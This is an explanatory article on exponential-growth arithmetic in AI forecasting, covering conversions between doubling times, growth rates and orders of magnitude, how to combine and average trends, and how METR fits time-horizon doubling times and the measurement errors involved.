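# Doubling times and growth rates in forecasts of AI compute, capability and self-improvement

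## Exponential growth and what forecasters measure

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence are extrapolations. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown for some years, estimates how fast it grows, and works out when it will reach a level that seems important, such as the point where an AI system can do a month of a programmer's work unaided. Forecasters usually express the growth rate as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double at its current pace. A well-known example comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. Among leading models, that length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Among those released since 2023, it doubled slightly faster than every four and a half months.

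Both figures describe exponential growth, and the arithmetic of exponential growth is short enough to set out in full.

### Growth that compounds

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount it gains in a short time is proportional to its present size. Once it is three times as large, it gains three times as much per month. In symbols:

A(t) = A₀ · exp(g·t)

Here A₀ is the starting level, t is the time since the start, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The constant g is the growth rate, which is the change per unit of time divided by the current level. The derivative of A(t) is g·A(t), and dividing that by A(t) gives g, regardless of the date or the level.

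Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 100 a year doubles in the first year, takes two more years to double again, and then four more. If it grew exponentially with a one-year doubling time instead, it would double every year.

Exponential growth can be fast or slow, depending on g, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double.

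Taking the natural logarithm of both sides (the natural logarithm, ln, undoes exp) gives:

ln A(t) = ln A₀ + g·t

This is the equation of a straight line with slope g, which is why charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A quantity that doubles every seven months rises by the same height every seven months, and its points fall on a straight line. The line bends upwards when the growth rate rises and flattens when it falls.

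Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, and the figures Lee lists show why. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the figure was about 12 hours. On an ordinary axis that reached 12 hours, GPT-4 would sit roughly half of one per cent of the way up. OpenAI's o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024, would still be in the bottom 6%, and nobody could read a trend from the early years.

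### Converting between growth rates, growth factors and doubling times

Forecasters can describe the same trend as "3.3x a year", "a seven-month doubling time", "half an order of magnitude a year" or "a growth rate of 1.19 a year". Converting one to another takes one line of arithmetic.

The growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by in a stated period. Over one year it equals exp(g), where g is in units of "per year".

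The doubling time D is the time after which exp(g·D) = 2. Taking logarithms gives g·D = ln 2, and therefore:

D = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

If D is in months, a year holds 12/D doublings, and each of them multiplies the quantity by two. So:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/D)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The number of orders of magnitude gained per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or about 3.61/D, where D is the doubling time in months. A quantity that gains one order of magnitude a year therefore doubles about every 3.6 months.

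| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth rate per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 10.8x | 2.38 | 1.03 |
| 4 months | 8x | 2.08 | 0.90 |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 2x | 0.69 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, a quantity that doubles in a year gains 100%, but its growth rate is 0.69 a year, not 1. The growth rate applies continuously to a growing base, so a rate of 0.69 is enough to double the quantity in a year. At the rates typical of savings accounts, the yearly gain and the growth rate are nearly equal, so bankers can estimate the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gain. This rule is inaccurate at the speeds common in AI. For a gain of 100% a year, it gives a doubling time of 8.4 months instead of 12.

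A growth rate is meaningful only if its time period is stated. For example, a seven-month doubling time corresponds to a growth rate of 0.099 per month, or 1.19 per year.

Rounding a doubling time can also change a forecast considerably, because the doubling time sits in an exponent. METR's seven months is rounded from a fitted value of 196 days, which is closer to six and a half months. Seven months converts to growth of 3.3x a year, and 196 days to 3.6x. For models since 2023, METR estimates 131 days, or 4.3 months. People commonly shorten that to four months, which raises the yearly factor from 6.9x to 8x. Over three years, a doubling time of 131 days gives growth of about 330-fold, while four months gives 512-fold.

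Calculating a doubling time from measurements takes at least two observations. The growth rate is the difference between the logarithms of the two levels, divided by the time between them. Lee's list has GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 at 3 hours in August 2025, a 45-fold increase in 29 months. Since ln 45 is 3.81, the growth rate is 3.81/29, or 0.131 per month, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.131, or about 5.3 months. Because an error in either measurement would directly affect this estimate, METR fits a line through many models instead.

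The formulas are exact only while g is constant. When g changes, each still describes the pace at a given moment, but converting the average growth rate into a doubling time no longer gives the average doubling time.

### The quantities that forecasters follow

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ of them. Training compute is an input to AI development and does not measure how good the resulting model is.

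Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the operations, each operation is worth three of the old ones. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. To illustrate with round numbers, if physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude. Doubling times do not add in this way, since physical compute alone would double every 6 months and efficiency alone every 7.6 months, while effective compute would double every 3.3 months.

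The time horizon, the measure used in the opening example, comes from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. An agent here is a model equipped with tools and left to work through many steps. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and it typically finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a single thousand-hour task.

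The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, computes it from results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index explains that combining benchmarks allows comparisons over long periods, which a single benchmark doesn't because newer models all end up scoring near the top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two. Epoch AI could equally have chosen 30 and 50, so a doubling of the score would have no clear meaning, and forecasters state progress on the ECI in points per year instead.

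Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To compute the loss, researchers run the model on text kept out of the training data and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss on the company's own code is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to above 45%.

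Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss is independent of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Forecasters quote the loss as a fall per year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit OpenAI's figures with a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. The loss is the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity, so a steady yearly fall in loss is an exponential decline in perplexity. Again assuming natural logarithms, perplexity is exp(loss), and the slower fall shrinks it by about 2% a year and the faster one by about 14%. The decline cannot go on forever, because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle. This sets a floor on the loss,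 and OpenAI does not know where it lies.

### Why the doubling time matters

For a quantity that keeps growing exponentially, the wait until it reaches a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

waiting time = D · log₂(target / current level)

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. They would lengthen a time horizon from one hour to 1,024 hours, which is about half a year of full-time work at 40 hours a week. Ten doublings take 70 months (almost six years) if each takes seven months, and 40 months (a little over three years) if each takes four. Counting from December 2026, they would be complete in October 2032 at the longer doubling time and in April 2030 at the shorter one.

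The gap looks even wider if we compare the levels reached by a fixed date. After three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months has grown about 35-fold, and one that doubles every four months has grown 512-fold.

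## Constant growth rates and fixed doubling times

A quantity with a constant growth rate takes the same time to double at every point in its history. The proof is short. If the growth rate is a constant g, then A(t) = A₀·exp(g·t), and after a further time D the level is:

A(t + D) = A₀·exp(g·t)·exp(g·D) = A(t)·exp(g·D)

A quantity with a constant continuous growth rate g grows by a factor of exp(g·D) over any period of length D. This factor equals 2 when D = ln 2 / g, so the doubling time is fixed.

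The converse needs a little more care. Suppose that A(t + D) = 2·A(t) at every date. Taking the derivative of both sides gives A′(t + D) = 2·A′(t), and dividing this equation by the original one gives:

A′(t + D) / A(t + D) = A′(t) / A(t)

Each side is a growth rate, so the growth rate at any moment equals the growth rate one doubling time later. It therefore either stays constant or repeats in a cycle of length D. If it is constant, it equals ln 2 / D.

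A company has a cycle of this kind if it doubles its stock of chips every 1 January and buys none in between. On any date it owns twice as many chips as a year earlier, but its growth rate is zero for almost the whole year. Over any whole number of doublings the average growth rate is ln 2 / D, so the cycle has little effect on a long forecast. AI models also improve in jumps, at each release, and forecasters smooth the jumps by drawing a line through many releases.

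A forecaster can quote either the growth rate or the doubling time for a single trend that is known exactly. The choice matters when several trends combine or when the pace is uncertain.

### Combining trends

Many of the quantities in AI forecasting are products. The compute in a training run, for example, is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. As with effective compute, the growth rates of the two factors add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For factors X and Y, replacing each growth rate with ln 2 divided by a doubling time, and cancelling ln 2, gives the rule for doubling times:

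1/D = 1/D_X + 1/D_Y

Sevilla (2021), in *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes*, illustrates how hard it is to combine doubling times in one's head. Suppose that spending on training runs doubles every 0.6 years and compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Spending then doubles 1.67 times a year and compute per dollar 0.4 times. Training compute is the product of the two, so their rates add to 2.07 doublings a year, which is one doubling every 0.48 years, or a little under six months. Averaging the two doubling times would give 1.55 years, which is too long because the product of two growing quantities doubles faster than either one.

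| Description | Spending | Compute per dollar | Training compute | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, years | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.48 | Reciprocals add |
| Doublings per year | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.07 | Add |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 | Add |
| Growth rate per year | 1.16 | 0.28 | 1.43 | Add |
| Growth factor per year | 3.17x | 1.32x | 4.19x | Multiply |
| Percentage gain per year | 217% | 32% | 319% | No simple rule |

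Economists often add percentage gains, and the error is negligible for gains as small as 2% and 3%. Here the two percentages add up to 249%, but the true combined gain is 319%.

The growth rate of a ratio is the numerator's growth rate minus the denominator's. If both grow equally fast, the ratio stays constant, so its growth rate is zero and its doubling time is infinite. If the ratio starts to shrink, its growth rate becomes negative, and the doubling time must be replaced by a halving time. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, a 2022 paper on modelling epidemics, likewise notes that doubling times can be easier to communicate while an epidemic grows, but less so when it switches between growth and decline.

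These rules don't apply to sums. If two companies start with 100 chips each, and one doubles its stock every 4 months and the other every 12, the growth rate of the total is the average of their growth rates, weighted by each company's share of the chips. The weights are equal at first, but after three years the faster company has 51,200 chips and the slower one has 800, so the total grows almost as fast as the faster company's stock. The total's growth rate therefore rises over time, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

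### Choosing a unit

Sevilla works at Epoch AI, where staff had debated for months how to report growth in quantities such as training compute. In a September 2023 post, Sevilla called doubling times a "terrible metric" that had become the standard, and argued for using orders of magnitude per year instead.

The main reason was that it makes mental arithmetic easier. Forecasters often want to know how long it will take to get from the scale of current training runs, which was then about 10²⁵ FLOP, to a threshold such as 10³⁰, five orders of magnitude higher. If better hardware adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, investment 0.1 and better algorithms 0.5, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and reaches the threshold in five years. Sevilla adds that the wait would double to ten years if investment stopped growing, but the error is easy to spot in these units. Without investment's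 0.1, effective compute would still grow by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait would be about 5.6 years. It would take a halt in algorithmic progress to double the wait.

Sevilla also objected that doubling times are very sensitive to noise. Epoch AI's staff once suspected a mistake because a set of estimated doubling times ranged from days to years. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so it grows without limit as the growth rate approaches zero. A growth rate estimated at 0.7 a year, give or take 0.6, corresponds to doubling times from 6.4 months to 6.9 years.

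Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same day, agreeing that change per unit of time adds up better than time per unit of change. But Christiano weakly preferred doublings per year to orders of magnitude per year, because one doubling a year is already fast growth and a few doublings are easier to talk about than a fraction of an order of magnitude. Christiano also noted that there is no ordinary word like "doubling" for gaining an order of magnitude, but allowed that factors of ten might be more intuitive for policymakers, and perhaps even for machine learning researchers, who are used to scientific notation.

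Another commenter, Gavin, suggested quoting the growth factor per year next to the factor per decade, as in "1.4x per year, or 28x per decade", because very few people would correctly interpret 0.1 orders of magnitude (an increase of about 26%). Sevilla answered that Epoch AI's dashboard already showed yearly factors by default and that the public would understand them better. He added that multiplying factors is harder than adding orders of magnitude.

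An order of magnitude is about 3.32 doublings. Growth over successive periods can be added in either unit, so the choice between them depends mostly on the audience. Yearly factors are probably the safest for general readers, unless they need to combine them by hand, because yearly factors have to be multiplied.

### Averaging an uncertain pace

Suppose a forecaster thinks that some quantity doubles either every 4 months or every 12 months, with equal odds, and that it will keep to whichever pace is the true one. It then grows either 8x or 2x a year. There are at least three reasonable ways to average the two cases:

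| What the forecaster averages | Average | Growth factor per year | What it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 months | 2.8x | Expected date of reaching a given level |
| Growth rate, in doublings per year | 2 | 4x | Expected logarithm of the level at a given date |
| Growth factor per year | 5x | 5x | Expected level after exactly one year |

The wait for a target is proportional to the doubling time, so the expected wait depends on the average doubling time. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months, a target ten doublings away is either 40 or 120 months off, and the expected wait is 80 months. Counting from December 2026, the expected arrival date is August 2033. A forecaster who used the average growth rate instead would get 60 months, which is 20 months too early.

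The average growth rate correctly gives the average logarithm of the level, because the logarithm rises in a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. After three years the quantity has doubled either nine times or three times. The average is six doublings, a 64-fold increase, which is what three years at 4x a year produces. The average growth rate therefore suits any outcome that depends on the number of doublings, such as a test score that gains a fixed number of points each time compute doubles.

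The expected level does not grow at a constant rate. After three years the quantity has grown either 512-fold or 8-fold, an average of 260-fold, whereas three years at 5x a year would give only 125-fold. The yearly factor that matches the expected level is 5x over one year, 6.4x over three years and 7.5x over ten. It rises because the fast case makes up a growing share of the average, as it did with the two companies' chips. At three years the fast case contributes 256 of the 260, so a forecaster who quotes the expected level is mostly describing what happens if the doubling time is 4 months.

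Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, give the general formula. They are economists, and their uncertain quantity is the return on capital over centuries, which matters for deciding how much to spend now on preventing climate change. If the rate is rᵢ with probability pᵢ and never changes, the single rate that matches the expected value after time t is:

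R(t) = (1/t) · ln( Σ pᵢ·exp(rᵢ·t) )

R(t) starts at the average rate and rises towards the highest possible rate. Economists can also average the factors exp(−rᵢ·t), which convert a future sum into its value today. The rate implied by that average factor also starts at the average rate, but falls towards the lowest possible rate.

Both effects can appear in one forecast. Suppose the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 4 or every 12 months, as before. After three years a dollar buys either 512 or 8 times as much compute, which averages to 260 times. The price of a fixed amount of compute falls to either 1/512 or 1/8 of its present level, which averages to about 1/16. Both averages are correct, but the first is the relevant one for a buyer with a fixed budget and the second for a buyer with a fixed workload.

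Gollier and Weitzman show that, for investment decisions, weighting each case by how much an extra unit of consumption would be worth in it removes the conflict. The two methods then agree on a discount rate that declines towards its lowest possible value. A forecaster who only wants to state an expected level or an expected price has no such weights, and needs to say which of the two they mean.

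Medians mostly avoid this problem. If doubling times of 4, 7 and 12 months are equally likely, the median is 7 months, and that case stays in the middle if the forecaster ranks the cases by growth rate or yearly factor.

### Flat priors

The same problem affects priors, the probabilities a forecaster assigns before looking at the data. A forecaster with no strong opinion might say that the doubling time is between 4 and 12 months, with every value in that range equally likely. This flat prior over doubling times sounds neutral.

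Let x = 12/D be the number of doublings per year, with D in months, so that x runs from 1 to 3. Each month of doubling time carries a probability of 1/8. Changing the variable from D to x turns this into a probability density of:

(1/8) · (12/x²) = 1.5/x²

The density is 1.5 at one doubling a year and 0.17 at three doublings a year, nine times lower. A flat prior over doubling times therefore heavily favours slow growth. It gives a 25% chance that the quantity grows faster than 4x a year, which requires a doubling time under 6 months. A flat prior over the number of doublings per year, from 1 to 3, would give a 50% chance. Both priors cover the same range, and neither has been updated on any data.

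One way to avoid this problem is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the doubling time. The logarithm of the growth rate is a constant minus the logarithm of the doubling time, so a prior that is flat over one logarithm is also flat over the other. For doubling times between 4 and 12 months, this prior gives a 37% chance of growth faster than 4x a year.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, has the same advantage. If the doubling time is lognormal, the growth rate is too, with the same spread. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about the near future of AI, uses lognormal distributions for its parameters unless it states otherwise. One of its forecasters estimates that a superhuman coder, an AI system better at programming than the best people, needs a time horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month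 to 1,200 years. This interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since each end differs from the central estimate by a factor of 120.

If the growth rate has a lognormal prior and stays constant, the expected level is infinite at every future date, because as doubling times get shorter, the levels they lead to grow faster than their probabilities shrink. A prior that is flat over growth rates down to zero makes the expected arrival date infinite. Forecasters who use such priors have to report medians and percentiles rather than means.

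### Wording traps

Loose wording about growth rates can change an AI forecast several-fold because AI trends grow so quickly. It does little harm in economic forecasts, since economies typically grow by only a few per cent a year.

"A growth rate of 120% a year" can mean two things. If it is a continuous rate of 1.2 a year, the quantity multiplies by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, each year and doubles about every seven months. If it means that the quantity gains 120% over the year, the quantity multiplies by 2.2 each year and doubles about every ten and a half months. Over five years, the quantity grows about 400-fold in the first case and about 52-fold in the second.

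Readers can also confuse a percentage increase with the resulting multiple. A quantity that grows by 250% becomes 3.5 times as large, and it takes an increase of only 150% to make it 2.5 times as large. Sevilla reports telling people that model size had increased by 200%, meaning it had tripled, and finding that some thought it had doubled. The error compounds over time, since five years of growth at 2.5x a year multiplies a quantity by about 98, and five years at 3.5x multiplies it by about 525.

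The bankers' rule of dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gain fails at these speeds for a related reason. The exact doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the yearly gain as a fraction, and the rule treats ln(1 + r) as equal to r. A quantity that doubles every seven months gains 228% a year, but the rule gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, about half the correct answer. The rule makes growth look faster than it is for any gain well above 2% a year.

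### How people judge exponential growth

Doubling times are awkward to calculate with, but there is good evidence that people understand them better than growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, ran an online experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops because of COVID-19. The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They received a flat fee of 10 francs and were asked not to use a calculator.

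Schonger and Sele randomly split the students into four groups, which all read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Two groups read that cases would grow by 26% a day, or by 9% with countermeasures such as hand-washing and social distancing. The other two read that cases would double every 3 days, or every 8 days with countermeasures, which is almost exactly the same growth. Within each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the other estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. All four groups also estimated the benefit of the countermeasures, in cases avoided or in time gained.

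| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times | Share underestimating growth or benefit (rates / doubling times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% / 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% / 41% |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% / 87% |
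| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% / 21% |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54% / 28% |
| Days gained | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44% / 36% |

Doubling times helped in every row, although in the two rows about the benefit of countermeasures the difference in shares was too small to rule out chance. They helped most when growth was fast. Students who saw "26% a day" gave a median answer of 15,000 cases. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, without compounding, would give about 8,600. Students who saw "doubles every 3 days" gave a median answer of 256,000, which is roughly the result of eight doublings rather than the correct ten.

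Part of this advantage may come from easy arithmetic, since 30 days contain exactly ten doublings of 3 days and the starting figure is close to 1,000. The slow case is a better test because 30 days contain 3.75 doublings of 8 days, and doubling times reduced errors there too.

When growth was fast, students' accuracy depended more on what the question asked for than on whether growth was given as a rate or a doubling time. Among students who saw growth rates, 90% underestimated the growth when asked for a number of cases, compared with 42% when asked for a length of time. If this carries over to AI, people should find it easier to judge when a trend will reach some level than how high it will be in 2030. However, the experiment was about a disease, and its participants were students with no special training in mathematics.

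Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Of the students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times believed that most other participants had guessed too low.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, reanalysed the answers of these two groups and found that people judge a change in growth even worse than growth itself. The number of cases avoided is the number under fast growth minus the number under slow growth, and each student had estimated all three. If the answers were consistent, the estimate of cases avoided would rise by one for each extra case in the difference between a student's other two estimates. Among students who were asked about countermeasures first, it rose by only 0.37 if they had seen growth rates and by 0.14 if they had seen doubling times. Doubling times brought the median answer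 closer to the truth, but they did not make students better at comparing two speeds, which is what a reader must do when one forecaster expects a seven-month doubling time and another expects four.

Logarithmic charts can also help. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that people estimated how an epidemic curve would continue much more accurately on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one.

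Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner looked for the same bias in judgements about AI, in two experiments with several hundred people in the United States. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, published in April 2024, participants tended to underestimate AI capabilities, and they rejected unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. To illustrate the bias, Meikle says in the article that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is a million times larger, about 184 quadrillion dollars.

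## Fitting a doubling time to AI capability data

METR estimates doubling times in several steps. It times people on a set of tasks, uses those times to estimate how long a task each AI model can manage, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those task lengths. Some errors in the early steps cancel out, but others affect the doubling time.

### From human timings to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last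 seven are machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and METR counts each as 8 hours.

METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For the rest, METR used the times of paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product, so a task that takes one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as 2 hours. METR had no successful timing for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

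Each model then attempts every task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from a large family of similar ones, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others.

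Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes and a β close to 1. The curve therefore puts its chance of success at 80% for a 15-minute task, about 66% for a 30-minute task and 11% for an 8-hour task.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

The last step is a linear regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date:

ln h = a + g·(release date) + error

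Ordinary least squares picks the a and g that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The slope g is the growth rate, which can be converted to a doubling time. With logarithms, a model at twice the trend counts as just as far off as a model at half the trend. In a regression on plain hours, the newest models would dominate the fit.

Six models are enough to show how the regression behaves. Their time horizons, listed below, come from METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

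| Model | Release | Horizon with original tasks (minutes) | Horizon with revised tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

A least-squares line through the original horizons gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and a line through the revised ones gives 4.5 months. METR's own fits, which use more models, give 165 days (5.4 months) and 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023.

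The models and release dates are nearly the same in both fits, so the change comes mostly from the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Early models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher, which made the fitted line steeper. The doubling time is 21% shorter under the new tasks, and the growth rate is 26% higher. METR's description of progress as 20% more rapid refers to the doubling time.

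The choice of start date affects the doubling time as much as the choice of tasks. If we drop the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from the revised column, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 3.6. The fitted line then starts with the November version, which was hardly better than its predecessor and came just before a long period of improvement. In least squares, a model's influence on the slope is proportional to the distance between its release date and the average release date, so the oldest and newest models affect the slope most.

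METR's published estimates differ for the same reasons:

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 212 days (171–249) | 3.3x |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6x |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Original, without the shortest tasks | 191 days | 3.8x |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6x |
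| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10x |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17x |

The first row is the doubling time of "about seven months" from the 2025 paper. METR did not retest the pre-2023 models on the revised tasks, but when it combined their old time horizons with the new ones, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days.

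Later start dates give faster growth throughout the table. Progress may have sped up, but a later start also leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had this problem with their first data for the original paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months, or about three months using models from 2024 alone. They considered an extrapolation from so short a record unreliable, so they wrote the tasks that take under a minute. These were easy enough to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which extended the record back to 2019.

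The choice of models can also change the fitted trend. METR fits its trend to models that were at the frontier when they were released, and it does not test every release. It also plots each model at its release date, even if it tested an older version. Alexander Barry, who works on METR's time horizon analysis, notes that METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came from an early version that seems to have been notably less capable than the one launched in April 2026, so the plotted result is probably too low for its date.

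Fitting a single doubling time assumes that growth is exponential. According to METR, an exponential fits the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The evidence for an exponential is weaker in the more recent data alone. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the revised data and finds that they fit equally well but give very different forecasts.

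### Errors in the horizons

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the slope. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the two ends of that interval are 16 months of progress apart.

The interval is so wide because METR's tasks were almost too easy for Opus 4.6. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and its longest take about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Long tasks are expensive to add because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee estimates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

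*How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks took humans between 1 and 4 hours, the range that the best models' time horizons passed through in 2025. METR's revision of its task suite raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

In METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry measured the effect of several statistical choices. He wrote the note after METR corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty that made every success curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

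With a logistic curve, failing very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and for a model near the top of the task range, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

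Noise in the human timings probably inflates the newest horizons too. Barry estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than listed. Correcting for this might reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, although Barry considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible. He thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these statistical choices.

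Most of these errors have little effect on the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, the logarithm of every horizon falls by ln 2, and the fitted line moves down without changing its slope. An error in one recent model's horizon does change the slope, but only slightly. In the six-model example, cutting the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 35% lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 months to 4.7.

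Errors in estimated task length change the slope if they vary with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had estimated the time required. The annotators underestimated the time for the easiest problems, so weak models appeared weaker than they were. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for METR's own tasks over a similar period.

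An error of this kind distorts the trend more when the record is short. Suppose METR's task lengths are right for short tasks but double the true values for the longest. Correcting them would remove one doubling. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from about 2 seconds to 320 minutes, or 13.2 doublings, so removing one lengthens the average doubling time by 8%. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 there were only 6.5 doublings, so removing one lengthens it by 18%. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, says he expects timing errors to have little effect on the long-run trend. But he reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

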